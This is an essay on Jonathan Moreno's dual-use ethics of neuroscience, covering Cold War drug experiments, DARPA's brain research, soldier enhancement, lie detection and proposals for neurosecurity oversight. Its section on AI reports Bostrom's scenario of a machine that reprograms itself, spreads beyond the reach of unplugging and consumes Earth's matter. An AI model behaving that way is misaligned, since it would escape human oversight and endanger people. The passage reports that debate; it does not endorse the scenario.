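# Jonathan D. Moreno on the dual-use ethics of neuroscience

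## Who Moreno is and what he means by dual use

Jonathan D. Moreno (born 1952) is an American bioethicist and historian of science, now professor emeritus at the University of Pennsylvania, who writes about what armies and intelligence agencies want from brain research. Much of that research is "dual use", which can mean either that soldiers and civilians both want a technology or that people can use it to help or to hurt. Moreno uses the term in both senses. His best-known book on the subject is *Mind Wars* (2006, revised 2012). The most compact statement of his views is a 2012 *PLoS Biology* paper he wrote with Michael Tennison, then at Wake Forest University.

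Moreno argues that neuroscience that may heal patients also interests defence agencies, which will go on using it whether or not academics approve. If universities refuse to take part, he expects the work to continue in secret, where nobody outside can check it. He therefore wants neuroscientists to think about who might use their results, discuss it in public and help write the rules, and he wants ethicists to treat defence as part of their subject. He does not give a formal procedure for deciding whether a given experiment should go ahead, so two people who accepted everything he says could still disagree about a particular one.

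### From secret experiments to brain research

Moreno came to neuroscience through the history of experiments on people. In the mid-1990s he worked on the staff of a presidential commission that investigated radiation experiments on human subjects during the Cold War. His book *Undue Risk* (2000) covered the full range of tests that governments had run on people for national security. In a 2006 essay for the Center for American Progress, *The Role of Brain Research in National Defense*, he says this work made him alert to how science, ethics and defence are entangled. *National Security, Neuroscience and Bioethics* (Burke 2006), an interview with Moreno, reports that when Moreno was ten, his father, a psychiatrist, brought two dozen subjects to the sanatorium he ran to observe the effects of LSD on them.

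During the Korean War, American officials suspected North Korea and China of using hallucinogens to "brainwash" prisoners. The CIA and the US Army took a strong interest in such drugs themselves, and *DARPA on Your Mind* (Moreno, 2004) describes their experiments. Under the code name MKULTRA, the CIA gave LSD to people without their knowledge. One of them, the army anthrax specialist Frank Olson, fell to his death from a New York hotel in 1953. The same year, a tennis professional died of a mescaline overdose at New York State's Psychiatric Institute, which had admitted him for depression. He did not know that he was part of an experiment, conducted under a secret contract between the state and the Army's chemical branch. During the 1960s the Army gave LSD to thousands of soldiers. Many seem to have known that they would get a hallucinogen at some point, but not where or how.

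The Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after the trial of Nazi doctors, already prohibited all this. It opens by making the subject's voluntary consent essential. Less than two months after the tennis player's death, the secretary of defense made the code Pentagon policy for experiments in atomic, biological and chemical warfare, but he did so in a top-secret memorandum. The government went on funding psychological experiments without adequate consent through the 1950s. This record makes Moreno's later insistence on openness easier to understand, because hardly anyone can enforce a rule when both the rule and the experiments it covers are secret.

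The same history makes the subject awkward to discuss. Moreno often hears from people who believe the government has experimented on their minds. He thinks they are mistaken, but he finds an "irreducible kernel of truth" in what they believe, because scientists with security funding did pursue something like mind control. He told Burke he wants to distance himself from the conspiracy theories. In the 2004 article, he treats reports of Russian weapons that disrupt the brain remotely as highly disputed.

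### What DARPA is

Most of Moreno's modern examples involve the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's science agency. The United States founded it in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, and added "Defense" to its name in 1972. According to Defense One (2018), the agency's first job was to speed America into space, but within a few years it was also funding both research on "man-computer symbiosis" and Project Pandora, a classified programme of mind-control experiments. DARPA-funded researchers later helped invent stealth aircraft, drones, GPS devices and voice recognition, and the Internet also began at the agency.

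Moreno rather admires DARPA. In the excerpt from *Mind Wars* that its publisher, Bellevue Literary Press, has put online, he describes an agency that funds ideas that are unlikely to succeed and waits decades for results. About nine in ten of these ideas fail, including a mechanical elephant for the jungles of Vietnam. He puts the agency's budget at around $3 billion and estimates that about 90 percent of it supports university research. He calls DARPA a science agency, not an espionage agency, and most of its work is unclassified. In *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, Tennison and Moreno (2012) put its funding for cognitive neuroscience in fiscal year 2011 at about $240 million, compared with $113 million for the Army, Navy and Air Force combined.

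Because DARPA is relatively open, Moreno uses the public record of what it funds as a guide to what interests the military. The agency's managers have to persuade the Pentagon that each project meets some military need, however remote. His inference seems fair but limited, because a remote need is little evidence that anyone plans to put a device in the field. The public record is also skewed toward the most transparent agency. Moreno acknowledges that outsiders cannot know whether the CIA is also working on the brain sciences, and that figures for secret research budgets are guesswork.

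### The subject that neuroethics left out

Neuroethics is the study of the ethical, legal and social questions that arise from brain research and its uses. Its questions include whether healthy students should take attention drugs and whether a court may look at a defendant's brain scan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Neuroethics*, the field began to draw significant attention with "Neuroethics: Mapping the Field", a meeting that the Dana Foundation, a sponsor of brain science, organised in San Francisco in May 2002. More than 150 scientists, doctors, philosophers and lawyers attended. The Dana Foundation's proceedings, *Neuroethics* (2002), list sessions on Alzheimer's disease, on the meaning of "enhancement" and on cyborgs and the sense of self.

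Moreno spoke on the opening panel. In his part of Moreno, Churchland and Schaffner's *The First Neuroethics Meeting* (2017), he recalls that it took him most of the day to notice that no speaker had considered why national security agencies might want modern neuroscience, or what ethical problems would follow if they did. When he remarked on this in the closing discussion, he had the impression that everyone thought he was from Mars, apart from one British gentleman who gave him a knowing smile. Moreno was recalling this fifteen years later, but the organisers' own account of their field fits his memory. As the Dana Foundation's *Neuroethics* (2023) summarises it, neuroethics should examine how doctors, judges, lawyers, insurance executives, policy makers and the public will deal with findings about the brain, a list that does not mention soldiers or intelligence officers.

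The question reached a much larger audience in June 2003, when Nature published an editorial, "Silence of the Neuroengineers", about scientists who connect brains to machines. One group had steered a rat by sending signals to electrodes in its brain, and others had taught a monkey to move a robot arm with signals from its brain. DARPA was funding a significant share of such work in the United States. The editors pointed out that military personnel might one day receive commands through implants or be wired directly into their equipment. They argued that scientists whose research could make this possible had a duty to say whether they supported it and to answer people who objected. But many of the DARPA-funded researchers the journal approached were reluctant to debate military uses because, they said, the agency's goal was still many years off. The editors did not accept this as a reason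 to wait, and wrote that "simply taking DARPA's money, and citing possible medical benefits, is not enough."

DARPA's chief scientist sent an indignant letter which, in Moreno's summary (*Neuroethics and the Third Offset Strategy*, 2017), suggested that the editors were prejudiced and had failed to take account of the medical advances that DARPA's neuroscience could bring. The reply had some merit, since better artificial limbs are a real good and defence money was helping to produce them. But it did not answer the editors' point that the medical benefits, which they had not denied, did not excuse anyone from discussing the rest. Moreno comments that the medical promise puts critics of "militarized" science in an awkward position, because they must object to the funder without seeming to object to help for severely disabled people.

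*DARPA on Your Mind* followed in 2004 in Cerebrum, the Dana Foundation's magazine. It discusses the drug experiments of the 1950s alongside DARPA's newer projects, such as a programme to keep soldiers alert for up to seven days without sleep. Moreno asks who would volunteer for the first trials and who would review them if they were secret. He also speculates about airport scanners that pick out travellers whose brains show signs of aggression, which would require brain imaging to work at a distance. His main complaint is that he saw no public debate about the brain and national security similar to the one in genetics, where scientists had set aside money for ethics from the start of their big government programme.

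The columnist William Safire, who had hosted the 2002 meeting, then asked whether Moreno would turn the article into a book, and *Mind Wars* appeared in 2006. While he was writing it, several neuroscientists did not want to talk about defence on the record, a reluctance that *Nature* had described, but others agreed to, as did some former agency employees. Moreno soon became an adviser too, serving on the National Research Council committee that wrote *Emerging Cognitive Neuroscience and Related Technologies* (2008), which the Defense Intelligence Agency had commissioned. This work gave him a closer view than most ethicists have, and it put into practice the engagement he recommends. In 2017 he still thought that ethicists were neglecting what he calls neurosecurity, the national-security side of brain research, and he described ignoring it as "scholarly malpractice".

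### Two senses of one phrase

In the first sense of dual use, a technology has both civilian and military users. Moreno's plainest example comes from the 2006 Center for American Progress essay. A device that lets an officer see whether a pilot is taking in too much information could also let a nurse check on a brain-injured patient at home, and neither use has to harm anyone.

The second sense concerns benefit and harm. Surgeons use anaesthetics to spare patients pain, but Russian special forces used a gas, later identified as a derivative of the anaesthetic fentanyl, to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre. In *When neuroscience leads to neuroweapons* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Moreno and the philosopher Nicholas Evans discuss the case and argue that no such gas can be reliably non-lethal, because the dose that puts one person to sleep may kill someone older, younger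 or allergic.

Moreno knows that "dual use" is ambiguous. Tennison, Moreno and Giordano, in *Social and Behavioral Sciences for National Security*, set out its two meanings as separate but related, and a University of Pennsylvania description of one of his lectures gives the term "at least two axes". He uses whichever meaning suits his subject. Tennison and Moreno (2012), which is largely about what the military funds and wants, defines dual-use research as being "of both military and civilian interest". Moreno (2016), in *The Emerging Life Sciences and the National Security State*, argues for bringing some brain technologies under the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, and uses the phrase for research that can serve "malign as well as benign purposes". In the 2006 interview with Burke he used both senses together, saying that the new tools can serve military and civilian ends and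 can heal or harm.

Whether a use is civilian or military does not settle whether it is good or bad. A robotic arm for a wounded soldier is a military project with a clear benefit. In the 2006 essay, Moreno worries that techniques for managing guilt and fear might spread from the battlefield to civil authorities or criminals, who could do harm with no army involved. He also does not regard defence interest as wrong in itself, and he told Burke that DARPA ought to be interested in neuroscience.

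The difference also matters for policy. According to a reply in *Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the term before 2001 generally meant civilian and military use, and it often came up in discussions of export controls. The benign and malign sense arose after researchers in Australia accidentally made a lethal pox virus. National Academies reports in 2004 and 2017 rejected export controls as a way to handle dual-use research in the life sciences, so a remedy for one problem may not suit the other. Evidence that the Pentagon wants a brain technology establishes dual use only in the older sense, and anyone who wants to restrict the technology still has to argue that its use would do harm.

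Even in that older sense, Tennison and Moreno think the brain sciences are unusual. Technology has often passed from the armed forces to civilians, as the Internet did, but in neuroscience they find that civilian research is ahead and the military is eager to draw on it. A laboratory that has never applied for defence money may therefore still be producing something a defence agency wants.

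## The military uses of brain research in the 2012 paper

Tennison and Moreno discuss three kinds of research that interest defence agencies: devices that connect brains to machines, drugs and stimulation that might improve healthy soldiers, and methods for detecting lies or questioning prisoners. They worry that an agency may deploy any of these tools before anyone has shown that it works, because security agencies want the most promising thing they can put to use, while scientists test a result slowly before they rely on it.

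The 2012 paper lists cognitive neuroscience funding for fiscal year 2011 as $240 million for DARPA and $113 million for the armed services, with $55 million for the Army, $34 million for the Navy and $24 million for the Air Force. These figures come from budget requests and cover more than most people would call neuroscience. DARPA's total includes cognitive computing and machine intelligence as well as neural devices and artificial limbs, and the Army's includes robotics. The figures are good evidence of serious Pentagon interest, but they overstate what it spent on the brain itself and don't separate medical uses from combat uses.

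### Connecting brains to machines

A brain-computer interface turns brain activity into commands for a machine, or sends signals from a machine to the brain. Some interfaces use electrodes implanted in the brain to pick up the firing of nerve cells. Software then works out which movement the person intends. Others measure brain activity from outside, usually by electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. EEG avoids surgery, but the skull and scalp weaken the signal.

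Doctors want these devices mainly for people who cannot move or speak. In the BrainGate trials, paralysed volunteers with implanted electrodes learned to steer a computer cursor. Tennison and Moreno credit this research with 1,000 days of continuous control. The title of the study they cite refers only to one person with tetraplegia who could move and click a cursor 1,000 days after the operation. That is good evidence that an implant can last almost three years, but not that anyone used it continuously or that it would last as long in other patients.

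Several military projects in the paper monitor a soldier's brain. DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme worked on a "cognitive cockpit", which would record a pilot's brain activity and adjust the controls and displays to match. If the pilot was visually overloaded, the system could deliver a warning by sound or hold back less urgent information. DARPA seems to have dropped the programme's name by 2012, but it was still paying for similar work. One project was a pair of binoculars that would detect the brain's response to a danger the user hadn't yet noticed, and then alert the user.

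Signals can also travel into the brain. An artificial hand could supply a sense of touch by stimulating the cortex, and a helmet could combine a sensor that detects declining brain function with a magnetic coil meant to correct it. The ethical problem is more serious here, because a device that corrects a soldier's brain activity may let someone else influence that activity.

Tennison and Moreno also worry that brain interfaces would distance soldiers from killing. In 2007 researchers taught a monkey to control a walking robot on the other side of the world with its brain signals, and Tennison and Moreno find it easy to imagine machines making ground troops obsolete, though one monkey is little evidence for that. They point out that aircraft and drones had already distanced soldiers from their enemies, so a brain interface would worsen an existing problem.

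Medical implants have advanced since then. One BrainGate volunteer drank coffee using a robotic arm, and in 2021 the group announced a wireless version that freed users from the cables connecting them to a computer. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, to start what the company calls the first American pivotal trial of an implanted interface. This late-stage study could support an application to sell the device, which remains experimental. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that more than 30 people had already taken part in Neuralink's work and that people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses them, may be eligible for the new trial.

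This progress does not carry over easily to healthy soldiers. In *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022) quote estimated risks of 20 to 40 percent for surgical complications and 24 to 50 percent for hardware complications. A paralysed patient might reasonably accept those risks, but a fit 20-year-old has much less to gain. DARPA decided in 2019 that able-bodied troops would need interfaces that do not require surgery. Its research teams were trying light, sound and electromagnetic fields, in some cases with tiny transducers that they would deliver to the brain without surgery.

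In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a survey for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) write that military applications of neurotechnology are in their very early stages, with much of the research confined to laboratories in a few countries. They consider steering drones with brain signals among the more probable uses, and a commander manipulating soldiers' behaviour through their implants among the more speculative.

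The idea behind the cognitive cockpit is still being pursued in a more modest form. In *AI-powered military neurotech*, Sternstein (2026) reports on a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and Neurable, a consumer company, are studying whether headphones with electrodes can track service members' cognitive fitness. The Air Force is at least testing the method first, but some scientists told Sternstein that the ability to monitor a soldier's mental state may outpace the ability to protect the data from misuse.

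### Enhancing healthy soldiers

Warfighter enhancement means using drugs or devices to raise a healthy soldier's abilities above normal. Many of the methods began as treatments. Methylphenidate, for example, helps patients who have trouble concentrating. Healthy students also take it before exams, although researchers disagree about whether it improves their work.

Armed forces have long given pilots amphetamines, or "go pills", to keep them awake on long missions. The practice came to public attention in 2003 through the case of two American pilots who had been taking the amphetamine Dexedrine when they accidentally killed four Canadian soldiers and injured eight in Afghanistan. The drug may have caused the mistake, but pilots who need a stimulant are usually tired, and tired people make mistakes too, so it would be hard to assign blame when taking a drug is part of the job.

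Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, offered an alternative. In a 2008 comparison for the US Army, amphetamines and modafinil did about equally well at limiting mental decline from fatigue. By 2016, Moreno wrote, the Air Force had approved modafinil. It has gone further into service than any other newer method in this group, but its benefit seems greatest in people who have gone without sleep, so it is closer to a way of keeping tired soldiers functional than of making rested ones cleverer. In a DARPA-sponsored study, a nasal dose of the brain chemical orexin-A restored the short-term memory of sleep-deprived monkeys.

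Neuromodulation changes brain activity with magnetism, electric current, ultrasound or similar means. In transcranial magnetic stimulation, a coil above the head sends magnetic pulses through the cortex and alters how often certain nerve cells fire. Doctors hope to treat stroke, dementia and depression this way. Some studies have found that it sharpens the vision of healthy people, which would interest snipers and fighter pilots. In 2009, a National Research Council committee advised the Army to keep in-helmet and in-vehicle versions in its long-term plans. Direct current stimulation is much cheaper because it needs only a nine-volt battery and a couple of electrodes, so Moreno lists it among technologies that terrorist groups could obtain as easily as armies.

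In 2012 Tennison and Moreno wrote with some confidence that direct current stimulation could improve learning and memory. Moreno was more careful in 2016, writing that it "might turn out to be" as useful as magnetic stimulation. Moreno and colleagues describe a stimulation headset, the Halo Sport, that was designed to improve physical performance and had only anecdotal support as an aid to thinking. Navy SEALs reportedly tried it at five sites for cognitive enhancement before the question was settled. The reported results were good, including some relief from the effects of lost sleep, but Moreno and colleagues cite no controlled trial. In 2025 Mantellassi and Madziwa still wrote only that neuromodulation "could" improve alertness, concentration or memory, so the claim is not much stronger than it was in 2012.

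Propranolol is a heart drug that also interferes with the brain chemicals that bind emotion to long-term memories. Doctors hoped that a dose soon after a terrible event would make post-traumatic stress disorder less likely. Tennison and Moreno cite a 2002 pilot study, and Moreno's 2006 essay for the Center for American Progress gives its results. After a month, patients who took the drug scored lower on a scale of the disorder than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Three months later, none of them had a heightened physical reaction when asked to recall the event, compared with 40 percent of the controls. The 2012 paper also cites a 2008 study in which people took the drug after recalling an old trauma. That study also measured physical reactions. Reduced physical reactions are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence of the drug's benefit than fewer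 cases of the disorder would be.

For Moreno, the harder question is what would happen if the drug worked and an army gave it to soldiers before battle. It might spare them years of dreadful memories, but it might also stop them from associating what they did with bad feelings. In the 2006 essay, he asks whether anyone really wants "guilt-free soldiers". In asking this, he assumes that the drug would dull guilt as well as fear, which the trauma studies did not test.

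Moreno and 29 co-authors return to the problem in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* (Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues, 2025). They suppose that a future enhancement might prevent trauma by reducing a soldier's natural empathy when killing. They fear that if it were optional, officials might treat a soldier who refused it as having given up a claim to treatment later. They expected such issues to matter most within five to ten years of their workshop in June 2022, so preventing trauma this way was still only a prospect then.

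### Whether a soldier can refuse

Soldiers have less freedom to refuse drugs than students who feel pressure to take stimulants, who can usually decline, though at some disadvantage. Tennison and Moreno reproduce a passage from *Mind Wars* in which Moreno explains that American military law obliges soldiers to take treatment that keeps them able to serve. The law is less clear about experimental treatments, but in combat the government has tended to leave the decision to commanders. Tennison and Moreno also quote the writer Peter W. Singer, who thinks that the Pentagon's record with atomic tests, Agent Orange and Gulf War syndrome should not give the first enhanced soldiers much confidence.

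The rules for research are stricter. According to Moreno and colleagues, the Defense Department bars superior officers from taking part in recruiting subjects, guarantees subjects the right to leave an experiment and requires an independent monitor. They also argue that soldiers are not as vulnerable as children or prisoners, that they can make sound decisions, and that it would be condescending to rule out their consent in advance.

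These protections cover experiments, and most of them end once an armed force adopts an enhancement as a normal part of fitness for duty. If commanders adopt a device too early, soldiers lose the right to refuse it while its risks are still uncertain. This makes the gap between validation and deployment more dangerous for soldiers than the 2012 paper spells out.

Soldiers can feel pressured even without an order. Munyon (2018), in *Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface*, points out that they may feel they have to accept anything that might keep their teammates alive. Hereth and colleagues add that soldiers may worry about promotion, desirable assignments and looking disloyal. Such pressure may be strongest in elite units, and Gielas, in *Wounds and Vulnerabilities*, notes predictions that American special operations forces will be among the first to adopt brain-computer interfaces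 for enhancement. Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroenhancements in the Military*, a study of staff officers' attitudes that Moreno co-wrote, observe that a focus on the mission can threaten the autonomy of military doctors as well as soldiers.

### Detecting lies and questioning prisoners

The ordinary polygraph records blood pressure, heart rate and breathing. These are signs of stress, which an honest person may show and a practised liar may not. The polygraph does better than chance, but it is unreliable, and people can learn to beat it. Researchers therefore hoped to find signs of deception in the brain.

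One method uses the P300, a rise in voltage about 300 milliseconds after a person perceives something meaningful. An examiner could show a suspect a detail of the crime, such as a photograph of the weapon, and use EEG to see whether the brain responds as if it recognised it. A witness would also recognise the weapon, so the response is not evidence of lying or guilt in itself. Companies marketed the method as "brain fingerprinting" for national security, criminal justice, insurance fraud, advertising and medical diagnosis. In a much less contentious use, volunteers have spelled out words on a screen with the P300.

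Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) infers brain activity from the level of oxygen in the blood. DARPA funded early research that found lying involved a more complex set of brain processes than telling the truth. By 2012 at least two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, were selling fMRI lie detection, though many scientists disputed that it worked. No Lie MRI listed the Defense Department and the intelligence community among the customers it hoped to attract. The National Research Council committee on which Moreno served had warned in 2008 that a brain measurement, like a polygraph reading, does not directly reveal a psychological state.

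Even if the scans worked, forcing a suspect to undergo one might be unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment protects Americans from having to incriminate themselves, although courts may order a suspect to give fingerprints or blood. Tennison and Moreno report the argument that a compulsory brain scan is different because the evidence it produces is bound up with the person's mind and is not merely physical. The opposing view would be that a scan measures blood flow in the brain, which is also physical evidence. A forced scan might also count as an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment. The paper leaves both questions open.

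Researchers had linked the hormone oxytocin to trust and generosity, and the 2008 committee called it a "neuropeptide of interest" without explaining why. Tennison and Moreno warn that if the committee had in mind weakening a prisoner's resistance, that use might breach the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also insist that nobody had come close to confirming oxytocin as a truth serum. This seems right even if oxytocin does increase trust, because a prisoner who trusts an interrogator may still lie or be mistaken. Moreno mentioned the research again in 2016 and said it interested interrogators, but he offered no evidence that it had produced a usable drug.

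In 2006 Moreno wrote that some people hoped brain-based lie detection would replace torture. Munyon described how it could instead enable torture. He was more optimistic about the technology than the 2012 paper, and saw progress towards detecting deception reliably with EEG and near-infrared equipment, which is more portable than a scanner. But he feared that an interrogator could link a detector to a brain stimulator, so that each apparent lie caused pain but left no injury. He called non-consensual stimulation for interrogation clearly impermissible. He also noted that there was no international consensus on whether people have a right to keep their brain signals private.

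In 2025, Mantellassi and Madziwa still listed interrogation among potential military applications, most of which they placed in early research and development. Lie detection has advanced little compared with implants, which have reached late-stage trials. The 2012 paper's scepticism about lie detection has proved more accurate than the companies' advertising.

### Human-machine teams and artificial intelligence

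Moreno extended his argument to artificial intelligence in the 2016 article. The Pentagon was then promoting a "third offset", a strategy for staying ahead of China and Russia through new technology, and he noticed that much of it combined neuroscience with engineering. Machines would search large amounts of data for early warnings, help people make decisions and work beside them in teams. Brain research was relevant partly because the brain adapts as it computes, and engineers could use discoveries about how it does this to build machines that adapt as well.

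If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, it may be unclear who is accountable. Moreno thinks this problem can be solved and that governments can presumably agree on new conventions. He also reports the suggestion that programmers could build ethical rules into such weapons, which might then violate military ethics less often than people do.

Moreno draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to discuss whether people could control the machines. Bostrom argues that an intelligent machine could reprogram itself, build other machines and join them to its own system until its abilities far exceeded ours. If its goal were to solve a very hard mathematical problem, it could in principle use all the matter on Earth for that task, which might end human life even if the machine had no hostility to people.

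Moreno also reports the sceptics' replies. Computer scientists said that their machines are easy to hack, unplug or kick, and biologists doubted that any inorganic system could master all the skills of even a fairly simple brain. Neither reply fully answers the argument. Unplugging works on a machine in one place, but Bostrom has in mind one that has already spread to others. A machine also would not need every skill of a brain to be dangerous. The sceptics were also judging the AI of 2016, which was far weaker than today's. Moreno does not say who is right and moves on to human-machine collaboration, which he says is already here.

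The 2022 paper by Moreno and colleagues, which the US Air Force funded, covers an earlier stage of that collaboration, when researchers are still testing devices on soldiers. A medical trial normally has to promise a health benefit that no cheaper treatment can provide. Because an enhancement trial has no patient to cure, Moreno and his colleagues argue that researchers should have to show military necessity instead. The device must serve an important military purpose that existing methods cannot serve as well at lower cost. An ethics board can then weigh that necessity against the medical risk.

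The authors do not consider usefulness alone enough to justify a technology. They criticise a RAND Corporation study for asking specialists which interface capabilities would be useful in urban combat without asking them to compare these with existing equipment. They also object to a 2019 Army consent form for a trial of anti-fatigue drugs, which told volunteers little more than that they would contribute to knowledge about possible military uses. The case for implants in combat looks weak to them. They see more promise in scalp devices that speed up training and in earbud electrodes that might help soldiers learn a language.

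This partly answers the worry about haste, because researchers would have to explain why they need a device before they try it on anyone. But the test depends on which wars a government expects to fight, and the institution that wants the device employs the people who know most about that. A board without its own military expertise might have to rely on their judgment.

AI also makes consent harder. Moreno and colleagues point out that software that keeps adapting to its user may create risks nobody could have described at the start. Bioethics Today's *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* compares the interface to autocorrect, which sometimes changes what a person meant before they notice. A soldier could agree to wear the interface and still not understand how it was influencing a particular decision.

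Participants in the 2022 workshop behind the horizon scan began by assuming that AI would advise a human, who would make the decision. Hereth and colleagues report that some participants relaxed this assumption for tasks such as logistics, where a machine might make better decisions and removing people seemed to raise no pressing moral problem. In such cases, the best way to improve a military capability may be to remove the soldier from the task, and an army would then have no reason to enhance the soldier's brain for it.

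## Whether brain research is dual-use in the way biology is

Most of these devices and drugs are still far from routine military use, and Moreno wants scientists to work out how to govern them before they come into use, with biology as the model. In his 2006 essay for the Center for American Progress, he points out that atomic scientists had helped to control nuclear weapons and that biologists had become central to planning against bioterrorism. Neuroscientists had no such role, partly because they worked in separate disciplines.

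Moreno never sets out the comparison step by step. This reconstruction draws on the 2006 essay and the 2012 paper:

1. People could misuse some biological research to cause serious harm, so it warrants expert advice and review in advance.
2. Brain research can also heal and harm.
3. Security agencies fund brain research and watch it for things they can use.
4. Brain research therefore needs arrangements similar to those for biology.

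Few people would deny any of the premises, but the conclusion follows only if brain research is dangerous in roughly the way biology is. Armies also take a close interest in weather forecasting, which can save lives or help bombers find their targets, but nobody thinks it needs a national security board.

### The board Moreno proposed

Moreno proposed a National Science Advisory Board for Neurosecurity, modeled on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The government established the biosecurity board in 2004 within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. Experts from outside government serve on it and advise federal departments on how people might misuse new biology. Moreno's board would do the same for brain research. It would advise the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security, among others, and bring neuroscientists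 from different disciplines together to discuss policy.

The government does not seem to have created it. About ten years later, Tennison and colleagues were still asking which agency or organisation should review the ethics of brain research for national security.

A board on this model would have been a modest safeguard anyway. The biosecurity board gives advice when the government asks, according to its official NIH page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. Its 2024 charter estimates an annual cost of about $147,000, plus a fifth of one employee's time, and roughly three meetings a year, but NIH lists only one meeting between June 2017 and January 2022. Most meetings are open to the public, so a neurosecurity board would at least have given neuroscientists somewhere to raise concerns on the record.

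In September 2026, NIH listed five of a possible 25 voting members for the biosecurity board, and no meeting after November 2024. The board's charter was due to expire in April 2026 unless renewed. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed—and others are becoming less open* reports that the health department disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total. The biosecurity board may have more protection than most because a federal statute requires it.

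The rules for biologists have changed even more. In 2012 and 2014 the government issued policies on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and it updated them in 2024. An executive order in 2025 led NIH to suspend some experiments, and in July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, confirms that the new policy replaces the 2024 one.

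The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment. A single new review body must examine any project that might have such a result before an agency can fund it. Scientists who fail to recognise and report dangerous results can lose federal funding for up to five years. Agencies have 180 days to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until the new system is in place. Microbiologists have objected to the policy's breadth. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society ASM argues that the country should pay for safer laboratories and better training instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease.

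This policy barely affects the brain research that worries Moreno. Its definition of life-science research, reproduced in the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*, is very broad and includes pharmaceutical and biomedical techniques, so many neuroscientists will have to check their projects against the rules. But the gain-of-function ban applies to research "with a biological agent", and a study of electrodes or brain scans would not normally involve one. The rules on foreign research could matter more. The policy bars federal money for any life-science research in a "country of concern", and under the broad definition, that would exclude a brain-imaging study there as well as a virus experiment.

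Moreno wanted to borrow an advisory board from biology, but biology now has something much closer to a ban. A similar ban would be hard to write for neuroscience. Each of the seven outcomes makes an agent more dangerous no matter who holds it. A list for brain research would have to include results such as "keeps tired people alert" or "shows that a person recognises a photograph", and hardly anyone would want to stop funding all research that might produce those.

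### Military use and harmful use

Moreno's board would have had to decide which brain research to worry about. Military interest would have been a poor guide, as four of the technologies he discusses show.

| Technology | Who might want it | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosthetic arm | Amputees, armed forces | Restores movement and perhaps touch | Very little, unless someone adapts it for combat |
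| Modafinil | Patients with narcolepsy, students, air forces | Keeps people awake | Side effects, and pressure on pilots to take it |
| Incapacitating aerosol | Police, special forces | Might end a siege with less shooting | Kills some of the people who breathe it |
| Brain-scan lie detector | Lawyers, insurers, interrogators | Might support an honest person's account | Might incriminate an innocent person or expose private thoughts |

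All four have civilian and military users, if police count as civilians, but they differ greatly in the harm they could do. Hardly anyone would want to stop research on the arm, though Moreno suggested in 2016 that terrorist groups might be less inhibited than armies about recruiting fighters to have healthy limbs amputated and replaced with stronger ones. That would take a much better arm than any now available, and the possibility seems a weak reason to put prosthetics research under security review.

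Much of the ethical problem with modafinil comes from the commander who expects a pilot to take it. The aerosol is the closest of the four to what worries biosecurity experts, because the substance itself injures people who cannot refuse it.

The lie detector hardly fits the comparison with biology, because a detector that doesn't work can still put an innocent person in prison, while a germ weapon that doesn't work hurts nobody. Biosecurity rules become stricter as an agent becomes more effective, but the most urgent safeguard for lie detection is to stop people from using the scans before anyone has shown that they are accurate. An accurate detector would still threaten privacy, which is a reason to regulate who may be scanned but gives a review board little reason to object to the laboratory research.

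### Who the misuser would be

Much of biosecurity policy is meant to keep dangerous biology away from outsiders. An older NIH description of the biosecurity board defines dual-use research as legitimate biology that someone could misuse to create a "biologic threat" to public health or national security. The board is supposed to protect national security, but in most of Moreno's examples, national security agencies themselves want to use the research.

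Moreno's own account of biology shows that outsiders can exploit it more easily than brain research. In the 2016 article, he writes that the techniques of synthetic biology, which engineers new living things, are increasingly within reach of any bright high school student, and that the raw materials are getting cheaper. Few brain technologies are this accessible. An implant requires a surgeon, and a brain scanner is a large machine in which a person must lie still. Battery-powered brain stimulation is an exception, and Moreno worries that terrorists could use it. But they would presumably use it to improve their own members' thinking, and the evidence that it does this is weak.

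The worst misuse Moreno recounts was by the American government, whose agencies gave people LSD without their knowledge. This makes a board of federal advisers look less suitable, because it could tell the Pentagon what an enemy might do with a discovery but would have much more trouble restraining the Pentagon itself. The health secretary appoints the biosecurity board's voting members, while defence and intelligence officials have seats but no votes. A neurosecurity board would need at least that much separation from the agencies it advised, and probably more.

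Governments have built germ weapons too, so the contrast with biology is only partial. But states have a treaty against germ weapons as well as domestic rules, and the equivalent rules for brain research are patchy.

### Whether the field matters

Lowenberg, Simon and colleagues (2010), a group based mainly at Stanford Law School, raised a more general objection in *Misuse Made Plain*. They were replying to Jonathan Marks, a self-described "neuroskeptic" about security uses of brain science, but their argument also applies to Moreno's comparison. They define appropriate use as applying reasonably safe and effective technology, based on sound research, to a legitimate end. A government can therefore misuse neuroscience by relying on bad science or by using good science for a bad purpose.

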